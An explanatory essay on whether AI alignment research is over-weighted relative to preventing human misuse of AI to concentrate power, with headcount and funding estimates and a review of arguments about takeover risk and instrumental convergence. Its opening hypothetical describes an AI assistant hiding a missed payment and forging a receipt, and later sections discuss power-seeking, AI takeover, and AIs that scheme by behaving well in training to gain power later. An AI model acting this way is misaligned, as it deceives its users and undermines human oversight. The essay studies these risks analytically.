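# Is AI alignment over-weighted? The case for shifting effort to human misuse of power, and the replies

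## What the dispute is about

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. The worry behind it is that a very capable system could come to pursue aims nobody gave it, and that people might notice too late to correct it or switch it off. Critics, some of whom share this worry, argue that alignment gets too much of the money, talent and attention devoted to the dangers of AI. They would shift some of that effort to preventing people from seizing or abusing power with AI that works as intended.

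The dispute is about where an additional person or dollar would do the most good, not whether misalignment is a real risk. Someone can believe that a misaligned AI might end civilisation and still think the next capable graduate should work on something else.

### Disobedient systems and obedient ones

Suppose an elderly woman has an AI assistant that runs her bank account, and she tells it to pay her bills on time. During training, the assistant was rewarded whenever the accounts looked tidy, so it learned to make them look tidy. It hides a missed payment, and when she asks about it, it produces a false receipt. Neither she nor the company that built it wanted this. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

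Now suppose the assistant does exactly what her nephew, who has power of attorney, tells it to do. He has it move her savings into his own account, in amounts too small to set off the bank's alarms, and send her a cheerful statement every month. This is misuse, which means deliberately causing harm with a system that works as its user intends. The better training that would have fixed the first assistant would only have made this one more reliable at helping the nephew steal. To protect her, the aunt needs a second signature on the account, a bank clerk who becomes suspicious, or an assistant that refuses.

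The nephew's assistant has intent alignment, which means it tries to do what its developers or users want, whatever that is. This deliberately narrow usage goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In his *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), an assistant that buys apples because it believes its owner wants them counts as aligned even if the owner wanted something else, because it was trying to do what the owner wanted. Intent alignment alone doesn't protect the aunt from her nephew. An assistant that refused the nephew would have some measure of value alignment, which means acting on good values or fair rules even when the operator wants otherwise. It might also refuse the aunt if it misjudged her wishes badly enough, which is one reason people are wary of giving machines much value alignment. Many arguments about whether "alignment" helps against tyrants are really about which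 of these two kinds the speaker means.

Both dangers grow with the power of the AI system. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over humanity in pursuit of their own aims. In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to gain decisive control over everyone else. Human takeover is the extreme case of what Hadshar (2025), in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, calls AI-enabled power concentration, where AI leaves a few people with vast unchecked power. (80,000 Hours advises people on using their careers to do good.) Hadshar describes how a small group could use an AI workforce instead of human helpers to seize an institution, grow so rich that it can ignore institutions, or undermine other people's ability to see what is happening and organise against it. These three routes can reinforce one another.

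Misuse also covers the lone terrorist who gets help from AI with a pathogen. It matters whether a critic means him or the would-be dictator, because limiting the most capable systems to very few people makes the terrorist's job harder and the dictator's easier. Hadshar acknowledges this tradeoff. She lists a lower risk of catastrophic misuse among the possible benefits of concentrated power, and wider sharing of the best systems, where that is safe, among the remedies for that concentration.

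### Three different complaints

People who say that alignment is over-weighted may be claiming any of three things.

People who say alignment is over-weighted may mean that misalignment is too unlikely to deserve much effort. If so, the money is badly spent whether or not people would misuse AI to gain power. A reply has to rest on evidence about AI systems rather than about the people who might misuse them: how training shapes the systems, how they behave in tests, and whether power would be useful to a system with almost any goal.

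People who say alignment is over-weighted may mean that misalignment is a real risk but that effort is wrongly split between it and human misuse of power. Answering this complaint requires comparing how much work each problem gets now and what one more person could achieve on each. Evidence that AI systems lie or cheat doesn't answer it, because the people making the complaint already accept that evidence. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd takes misalignment very seriously and devotes most of his discussion of AI risk to it. Yet he calls the prevention of AI-enabled power concentration "far more neglected again", with tens of people working on it compared with perhaps a thousand on alignment and control.

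Or they may mean that alignment work itself makes it easier for people to misuse power. Hadshar suggests that power might stay distributed partly because fear of misaligned AI would make people who want power less willing to attempt a power grab with it. Alignment research that removed this fear would also remove the deterrent. Todd makes the weaker point that humans could use an aligned AI to concentrate their power. This shows that a danger would remain after alignment is solved, but it doesn't show that solving alignment would make the danger larger.

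If alignment work does harm of this kind, showing that misalignment is likely and that work on it is underfunded is no longer enough to justify more of it, because the harm of each advance must be weighed against the benefit. Defenders also have to show that the harm is small or that the same work protects against human misuse of power. Hadshar offers a possible example of such work, the alignment audit, which examines a model for hidden aims. These audits make it harder for AI systems or company insiders to tamper with the objectives of successor systems.

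The complaint that misalignment is unlikely is in tension with the complaint that alignment research helps tyrants by making AI obedient. If AI systems turn out obedient more or less by default, tyrants will have obedient AI whether or not anyone funds the research, so the research gives them little extra help. If AI would not be obedient without the research, then misalignment was a real danger. With some care, a critic can hold a version of both complaints, for example by arguing that alignment is easy but somebody still has to do the work.

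### Why a big problem can be a poor place for the next dollar

The complaint about the split of effort rests on a method of comparing problems by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. Robert Wiblin set it out in 2016 in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, building on earlier work by the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort on it would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already gets. Multiplying the three gives the marginal value of work on the problem, which is the good that one more unit of work would do, rather than the average value of all the work so far.

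Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, leaving harder ones for those who join later. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress. Ten new people would double a field of ten, but a field of ten thousand would need another ten thousand people to make the same progress.

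80,000 Hours gives two examples of important problems that may still be poor choices. Mass immunisation of children is among the most effective global health measures, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor may do more good elsewhere. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health in one way or another, and very few institutes work on its underlying causes, but many scientists believe it is extremely hard to do anything about. Critics of the present split think alignment has become more like immunisation, because it already receives so much attention. Their opponents can answer that power concentration may be more like ageing, because it may be very hard to make progress on.

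80,000 Hours warns that a problem's neglect is a good sign only if others neglect it for bad reasons, and Hadshar says that so few people have tried to prevent AI-enabled power concentration that nobody can yet tell how tractable it is. She also thinks the work could backfire. Publicity about how a small group might take over could give such a group ideas, or start a scramble in which each side grabs for power because it expects the others to. Although her profile ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, she advises most people to bear the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly. She thinks those well placed to work on it probably should. So even a strong case that the problem is neglected does not show that many alignment researchers should switch to it right away.

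The comparison also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours cautions that a narrowly defined problem tends to look better than a broad one. Almost nobody works on "extreme power concentration driven by AI", for example, but courts, legislatures, journalists and competition regulators have worked on the broader problem of "unchecked power" for centuries. Alignment is also hard to delimit. Companies that sell AI assistants have commercial reasons to want them to follow instructions, and alignment looks more crowded if their work on this counts. Nor can we assume that additional effort always has diminishing returns. If a nearly finished solution to alignment protects nobody, the last researchers could contribute more than the first.

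### The 2022 essay

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* (yieldthought, 2022), an early answer to this report's title question, argued that alignment mattered but that "alignment-first is the wrong order". The essay appeared on the forum LessWrong on 26 September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. It was a response to the Future Fund, a philanthropic body that had offered prizes of $500,000 for analysis that substantially changed its estimates about AI. One of these was a 15 per cent chance that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what humans can) arrived by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control. Some of the other entries on LessWrong's *Future Fund worldview prize* page disputed that estimate directly, with titles such as "Loss of control of AI is not a likely source of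 AI x-risk".

The argument is that people will use systems a little short of AGI for harm before AGI itself arrives, because AI improves in steps and each new capability spreads quickly from one laboratory to everybody. The makers of DALL-E, an image generator, had blocked pictures of famous people and pornography; when the freely available Stable Diffusion came out, these were among the first things people made with it. Humanity therefore has to survive deliberate misuse before it meets a misaligned AGI, and the Future Fund's 15 per cent figure is based on the unstated assumption that it will. yieldthought added that a system which refuses harmful orders from a cunning adversary would almost certainly also avoid doing harm its user never intended, so work on misuse would also help with alignment.

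Commenters raised two objections. One argued that a system that never does harm on anyone's orders must first do no harm on its own account. It would have to resist instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek power and resources because these serve most goals. On this view, solving the misuse problem already requires solving alignment. yieldthought conceded much of this for a world where AGI simply appears, but fell back on the claim that the misuse problem comes first. The second objection disputes that claim. Misuse could stop humanity from reaching the alignment problem only if it were catastrophic on the scale of extinction, and the commenter did not think systems short of superintelligence could cause that. yieldthought replied that somebody would tell each new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity. The commenter answered that this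 would start to work only at about the time when ordinary misalignment became deadly too.

The objection about scale seems the more damaging. Stable Diffusion is good evidence that people will misuse whatever they can get, but it doesn't show that the result is an existential catastrophe. In the comments, yieldthought put the overall risk from misalignment "well below 5%", because misuse might destroy us first, solving misuse might make alignment easier, or misuse might cause enough trouble to slow AI research. Together, those three possibilities would have to remove more than two thirds of the risk to bring it from 15% to below 5%, and yieldthought gave no estimate for any of them.

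The people who misuse AI in the essay are also mostly small actors: a vengeful ex, terrorists, pranksters on an internet forum, and a political party that wants to manipulate an election. The current dispute is more often about presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies.

### The later turn towards power concentration

By 2025 the complaint had moved closer to the centre of the community that had built up much of alignment research. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours first came out in April of that year. On 19 May 2026 Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, described the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Longtermists are people who give great weight to the far future. A decade earlier, in her recollection, they mostly tried to prevent events that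 would kill everyone, and now they more often talked about things like extreme power concentration. (One commenter remembered it differently: the narrow focus on extinction was itself a phase of two or three years before, and the longtermists of a decade ago talked more about positive visions of the future.)

Hutchinson had asked people what lay behind the shift, and she thought three of the reasons were solid. First, alignment looks more promising than it did. Ten years ago it seemed possible that AI would not grasp human goals at all, whereas current models can work out what a person wants from a short, vague request, and when they go wrong they often do so in ways people can understand, such as cheating to finish a task. More people also work on alignment now, so one more may add less. Second, progress has been continuous and fairly fast. A leap to superintelligence within days would leave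 nobody time to plot, and slow progress would give governments time to adapt, but the current pace lets a few people see what is coming and make plans before institutions adapt. Third, she described the American government as unusually opposed to AI safety legislation and less respectful of the separation of powers than one might have hoped.

A model's understanding of what people want eases the old fear that it would misunderstand them, but it doesn't show that the model is aligned. The nephew's accomplice and the assistant with the false receipt are trying to do different things, even though they may understand the aunt equally well.

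Hutchinson distrusted some other causes, which could have changed people's minds without giving them a reason to. The turnover of OpenAI's board made the hunger for power at AI companies vivid, even to people who should already have expected it. American politics had grown more tribal, so defending democracy felt urgent. The coalition worried about AI had also widened to include many people who care little about the very distant future and find a power grab easier to believe in than extinction. This gives longtermists an incentive, perhaps an unconscious one, to talk about power grabs. She suspected that she too was deferring to the general mood. She ended up inclined to rank the non-extinction risks somewhat higher than before, but was unsure that they were comparable in importance to extinction. She thought that most attempts to shape the distant future have effects that fade, while the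 effects of extinction plainly do not, although those of an AI-run regime that outlived its dictator might not fade either.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, replied in the comments that the contrast with extinction is misleading. In his view, humans survive in most cases where AI disempowers them, and some civilisation spreads to the stars in nearly all such cases, so AI safety is about who guides the future, not whether there is one. Another commenter objected that there are compelling arguments that disempowerment would most likely lead to extinction. If MacAskill is right, AI takeover and human takeover are the same kind of risk, and one can compare them by asking who would rule worse. He also saw the shift as partly a correction, since by his guess AI safety still received ten to a hundred times as much quality-adjusted money and labour from this community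 as extreme power concentration did.

MacAskill cited a small survey from the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. Respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they were probably self-selected. More importantly, the survey asked where to place one highly capable person who could work on anything, so a respondent could have ranked power concentration first while believing that AI takeover was the greater danger.

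## How many people and how much money go to each problem

MacAskill's estimate that AI safety gets ten to a hundred times as much as extreme power concentration is one person's guess about one community. Comparing headcounts and budgets for the two problems would be better. AI safety has a fairly detailed headcount, although it relies heavily on guesswork. The only figure for people working on power concentration is "a few dozen", and the funding figures for both problems are less complete than the headcounts.

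### Counting AI safety researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimates the full-time equivalents at each, counting two half-time workers as one. The 67 organisations still active in September 2025 had an estimated total of 604. The estimate for 49 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy was 500. Three years earlier, McAleese had estimated about 300 for technical research and about 100 for policy, governance and advocacy.

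For each organisation, he looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and the group's publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess. Some of the guesses look very low, such as 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. When a reader asked about this, he explained that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and had partly inferred their size from research agendas. He agreed that he could be underestimating, and that many other staff might work on safety some of the time.

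Another reader noticed that his estimates keep rising. In 2022 he thought there had been fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, and he now estimates more than 100 for that year. If each new list includes people the previous one missed, the current list is presumably missing people too, and the reader suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 people. But this extrapolation is rather weak, because part of the upward revision is an artefact. The new model gives every organisation its present staff from the day it opened, so DeepMind appears to have had 30 safety researchers in 2010.

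A better reason to think the count is low is that McAleese included only people at organisations he recognised as doing AI safety, so he missed academics who do the same research under another name. He also overcounted in places. For example, he lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The omissions probably outweigh the overcounting, though nobody has checked.

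*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) reported a newer count of 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with 119 of them at Anthropic. The leading AI companies had declined to give Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, their numbers, so she had Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff. Anthropic objected that 119 "materially understates" the number whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also thought the estimates too low, and none of the three offered a better one.

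McAleese counted 85 technical people at three of these companies and left out xAI. Replacing his 85 with Glass.ai's 373 raises his total from 604 to 892. The new total isn't a count of alignment researchers, because Glass.ai included people who keep systems secure or stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, as well as temporary fellows and bug bounty participants. Some of the 373 may also belong among his non-technical staff.

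Nobody seems to have published a full recount for 2026. At McAleese's fitted growth rate of 21 per cent a year, his 2025 count of 604 technical researchers would reach about 730 by September 2026. The number could easily be higher, since training programmes expected between 2,000 and 2,500 research fellows to finish in 2026, several times his 2025 count. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and experienced researchers who could supervise the graduates are scarce. Alignment may therefore feel more crowded to someone starting a career than the number of established researchers implies.

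80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives "around 1,000" as the number of people working on alignment and control (limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it were misaligned). Given the problems with McAleese's list, this seems a reasonable round number, but it could easily be off by several hundred either way.

### A few dozen people on the other side

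80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration at a handful of organisations, and fewer who do so full-time. This count is based on personal knowledge rather than a survey, so it will miss anyone who works quietly or belongs to a different community.

McAleese's tables give some independent support. None of his categories is about concentration of power. The closest are "lock-in risk research", with two people at Formation Research, and "whistleblower support", with five at the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Other groups on his list, especially those in governance, must spend part of their time on the subject, but he didn't try to count that time separately.

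If "a few dozen" means 36, the ratio is about 28 to one, well inside MacAskill's range. The agreement supports the estimate less than it appears to, because MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours and both describe a small community where most people know each other. His figure also covered all of AI safety, not only alignment.

The 16 people who answered his survey ranked human power concentration and misaligned AI highest. AI's effect on how people reason and coordinate tied for third with how to govern a world that has AGI, and both ranked above biological risks. Two or three more replies could have changed the order.

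### The money

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, with roughly $400 million in public grants in 2025. Its technical safety team, with three people investigating grants, gave out about $140 million that year, so much of the rest presumably went to policy, training and other work besides alignment research. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises rich donors, directed more than $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit whose concerns include AI misuse, gave about $30 million. Including smaller funders, the total is around $550 million, though this counts a little money twice because some of the funders give to one another.

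The total for 2026 will probably be much larger. A rough guess is $1.8 billion, based on funders' announced plans and their pace in the first half of the year, with more than half coming from Coefficient Giving. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is a large new source. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. Most of that $1 billion isn't for alignment. It also covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes, and even the "AI resilience" part includes protection for young users and preparation for natural pandemics as well as model safety. Perhaps $250 million of it will count as AI safety in a broad sense.

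In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of one public round of grants for work on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, with more money available privately. Coefficient Giving's technical team gave out 35 times that amount in 2025, and all of Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants came to 100 times that amount. These ratios compare one round of grants with a full year's giving. The $4 million also excludes the private money, whose size is unknown, and any governance funding that goes to work on power concentration. The true gap is probably smaller than a hundredfold, but closing it would take a lot of private money.

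Redwood Research, which works on AI control, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That is nine times the whole public programme on power concentration. McAleese had estimated Redwood's staff at ten the year before. Stan also described a next wave of philanthropy, worth $40 billion a year, that depends on two companies selling shares to the public. This money may not all go to AI safety, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed the other sums given here.

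Government staff are easier to count than government grants. McAleese counts 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute across his two lists, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, together about an eighth of his total. These staff are hard to assign to either side of the comparison, because a government body that tests models or enforces rules on AI companies may be working on misalignment, misuse or both.

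### Safety compared with building more capable AI

People who object to calling alignment crowded usually compare it with the effort to make AI more powerful. The 373 safety staff Olson counts are about one in thirty of the more than 11,000 people at the four companies. The other 10,600 include lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers. Even so, the four companies had about eleven employees for each of the 1,000 people that 80,000 Hours counts as working on alignment and control worldwide.

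The companies don't publish how they divide their budgets, so nobody outside can work out the same ratio in dollars. The dollar ratio is probably more lopsided, because computing power is a major expense and making a model more capable takes a lot of it. According to Olson's column, OpenAI promised in 2023 to give 20 per cent of its computing power to a new team, Superalignment, that would work on the safety of much more capable systems. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. The gap may also be widening. One commenter on McAleese's count inferred from the available data that capabilities research grows by 30 to 40 per cent a year, compared with 21 per cent for technical safety.

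Alignment also has few researchers compared with other big technical projects. Someone in the same discussion suggested that about 3,000 researchers worked on the Human Genome Project and about 2,000 on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Those figures came from ChatGPT with a web search, so they may be unreliable.

If safety as a whole gets far too little, that weakens any claim that alignment has more people than it can use. But it doesn't answer the critics who want to move effort from alignment to power concentration, because both problems can get too little while alignment still gets thirty times as much as power concentration.

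### What the companies study

It is hard to tell from headcounts which problems the companies' researchers work on, but their publications give some evidence. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. Corporate research had increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias, got less attention. They found gaps in research on areas including healthcare, finance, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive product features.

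This partly supports the critics, because the companies' published safety work leans towards alignment. But the gaps in that work are mostly about everyday harms, such as wrong medical advice, and studying those would do little to prevent a coup. Misinformation and persuasion are more relevant, since someone trying to concentrate power would want to control what people believe.

A smaller analysis shows how misleading published research can be as a measure of total effort. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used one of Google's Gemini models to classify 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index as safety work or not, based on their titles. The share about safety had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and fallen steadily at Anthropic. Readers then pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate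 site, which Finke hadn't searched. A more basic objection was that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable but are often willing to publish safety work, so safety's share of their publications can be far higher than its share of their research. This objection applies less to Strauss and colleagues' finding, which concerns the mix of topics within safety research, but companies may also hold back work on misuse that would help an attacker.

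### Two problems with the ratio

"Technical AI safety" is a wider category than alignment. McAleese's table, added up by category, has 100 people working on evaluations. Half of them are at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and whether people could lose control of the models. Another 21 people work in AI security. His largest category, a miscellaneous one with 190 people, includes research on jailbreaks, the tricks used to get a model to ignore its safety training. Much of this is work against misuse. Nobody has measured how many of the 1,000 people on the alignment side work against misuse. As an illustration, if three tenths of them do, leaving them out lowers the ratio from 28 to 19.

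Those 300 people don't count as working on power concentration, because stopping a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen does nothing about a president who controls the chatbot. But some technical work does protect against both an AI takeover and a human one. 80,000 Hours recommends auditing models for secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions, trained into a system, to serve a particular person or group. It also recommends tighter security inside AI companies, so that insiders can't tamper with a model unnoticed. If 100 of the original 1,000 people do this kind of work and are counted in both groups, the ratio falls to about seven. So few people work on power concentration that reclassifying even a few dozen changes the ratio a great deal.

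The other difficulty is how to count the judges, journalists, election monitors and others who already work against the abuse of power in general. Hardly any would say their job has to do with AI, but a would-be dictator with an AI workforce would still have to get past them. Suppose there are a million such people in the world, and that one thousandth of their effort would matter against an AI-enabled seizure of power. That is equivalent to 1,000 full-time people, which would make the totals for alignment and misuse of power about equal.

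| What goes into the count | Alignment | Power concentration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' figures, reading "a few dozen" as 36 | 1,000 | 36 | 28 to 1 |
| Leaving out 300 people who work against misuse | 700 | 36 | 19 to 1 |
| Counting 100 people whose work serves both on both sides | 1,000 | 136 | 7 to 1 |
| Adding a thousandth of a million people who guard against abuse of power | 1,000 | 1,036 | 1 to 1 |

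The last row depends on a number that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. 80,000 Hours thinks that present checks and balances suit a world where a ruler needs human soldiers and officials, who might refuse. If AI can do the work of those soldiers and officials, many of the million people could have very little effect, and the ratio would go most of the way back to 28. It also seems unfair to count so generously on one side only. If a tenth of the 11,000 people at the four big companies work full-time on making products follow instructions more reliably, including them would more than double the alignment side and make the last row about two to one.

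For someone deciding which of the two fields to join, the narrower counts are more useful, because the broader ones include people such as election monitors, who won't write tests for secret loyalties. By the narrower counts, alignment has at least seven times as many people. How much that should affect the choice depends on what each field could do with another person.

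## Whether advanced AI is likely to be misaligned

Whether a field of a thousand people is too small or too big depends largely on how likely an AI takeover is. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, made one of the most careful estimates in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke the argument for takeover into six premises and put a probability on each, which lets critics point to the premise they reject.

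### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith starts from the premise that by 2070 people will be able to build AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. He then argues that people will have strong incentives to build them, because systems that can plan are much more useful.

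His premise about misalignment is that it is much harder to build a system that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build one that will but still looks attractive enough to release. A system can learn the wrong aim because its trainers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it flipped the red brick over. Training that is too narrow can also cause this. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to seek the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad (2026) discusses both cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* but thinks they are far too mild to support the rest of the argument.

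The rest is about what happens after release. Some of these systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future.

| Premise | Probability, if the earlier ones hold | Running product |
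|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but tempting ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly everyone permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Because the probabilities are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the overall probability. Lowering the misalignment premise from 40 per cent to 10 per cent gives an overall probability of 1.3 per cent, and raising it to 80 per cent gives about 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the first two premises have already come true gets just under 10 per cent from Carlsmith's other four probabilities.

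When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. These figures correspond to geometric averages of 46 and 86 per cent per premise. So two people can disagree fairly mildly about each premise and still reach overall probabilities that differ by a factor of forty.

Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5 per cent to above 10 by May 2022. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, put his own numbers into the framework before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, which he then revised to about 4. Shah's estimates are close to Carlsmith's original one, but they are less independent than they look, since both men belong to a small field that attracts people who already worry about AI. Carlsmith makes the same point about himself and his friends.

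He also worries that his method may make the estimate too low. People are reluctant to call anything 98 per cent likely, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the final probability. When they judge the later premises, they may also fail to imagine fully that the earlier ones have come true. As a check he recast the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. But he already had his first answer in mind, so the check doesn't show much. A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, so he would add a percentage point or two.

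The total leaves out cases where people use AI to seize power for themselves. It can therefore represent the risk of AI takeover in a comparison with human takeover, but the risk of human takeover needs a separate estimate.

### Would extreme power serve most goals?

The argument that AIs with odd aims would struggle for power relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for many different goals. An assistant that only wants an old woman's accounts to look tidy could keep them looking tidy for longer if nobody were able to switch it off. Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but denies that it follows that agents will seek it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even an agent that does pursue power needn't pursue so much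 that humanity permanently loses control, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put the idea on a mathematical footing. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

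*R* is a reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, and *V*\* is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for the agent's current state, and *E* averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is roughly how well we would expect the agent to do from *s* if we didn't know what it wanted. Turner and colleagues proved that when one state leaves more futures open than another, it has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. They also proved that moves that keep options open tend to be the best.

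To see why, suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two spots and stay in whichever it prefers. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three final states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them, so the agent prefers the room in the other four. If the room had 99 spots, the agent would prefer shutdown in only one of every hundred possible orderings.

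Thorstad objects that an agent can avoid shutdown without trying to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad also thinks the threat is suspiciously easy to remove. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep in any number of ways but can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions would then favour Dreamland. If we accept that result as a guide to behaviour, we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If we think a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then we can't infer much about its behaviour from the number of states, including whether it would avoid shutdown.

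A simpler underlying problem is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. The theorem would be alarming if training assigned goals more or less at random, but training is an attempt to make some goals far more likely than others. Thorstad seems right that the theorems are not enough to show that AI would take over. But no theorem of this kind can settle whether training will succeed in instilling the right goals.

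Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, and he proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is at least as likely to prefer more power as less. But many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, with one sixth for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should choose the first option, which is certain to satisfy it, while the second would satisfy it five times in six. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a chance of a half instead of a third. Without knowing which kind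 of agent we face, we can't say which option gives it more power.

The ambiguity disappears when an agent could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that nearly any agent that maximises a goal would want such power, unless it was already very well placed or the attempt required great sacrifices. The theory predicts much less in a world of many rivals, where a bid for power is risky.

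The philosopher Nate Sharadin doubts that extreme power is worth having for most goals. Whether an action promotes a goal depends on the alternatives, and he argues that amassing extreme power generally does no better than amassing a moderate amount. Amassing extreme power also has drawbacks, and a specialised agent may reach its goal more directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that whether extreme power is worth having depends on the goal. "Have fun tonight" has a natural end, but a system told to maximise pleasure can always use more resources, and companies have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. They add that an agent with a better means to its goal can still use a lesser one as well. Drinking water may be the most important thing for staying alive, for example, but people look after their health in other ways too. And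 for a system far superior to humans, the drawbacks of taking power might be very small.

Dmitri Gallow reaches a more mixed conclusion. He agrees that advanced agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans might close options off, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that Gallow mostly studies single decisions, whereas the dangerous cases involve long sequences of them, and that his short treatment of sequences doesn't contradict instrumental convergence. This reply is rather thin, because it shows that Gallow hasn't refuted the thesis but leaves standing his point that power for an AI need not mean less power for humans. Tarsney makes a similar concession with the example of friends ordering pizza who would all defer to whoever speaks first, so that each has complete power over the toppings and nobody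 has lost any.

Both replies to the sceptics are strongest when the AI is so powerful that a takeover would take little effort and be likely to succeed. They therefore have little bearing on a weak system with slightly wrong aims. Bales similarly concludes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting AI to become that powerful is speculative.

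### Counting possible goals

Some people reach a high probability of misalignment by counting possible goals. They reason that many more goals would lead an AI to turn on us than wouldn't, so training will probably produce a bad one. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith applies a version of this argument to "schemers", AI systems that behave well during training in order to gain power later. He argues that a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because any such goal gives it a reason to score well now.

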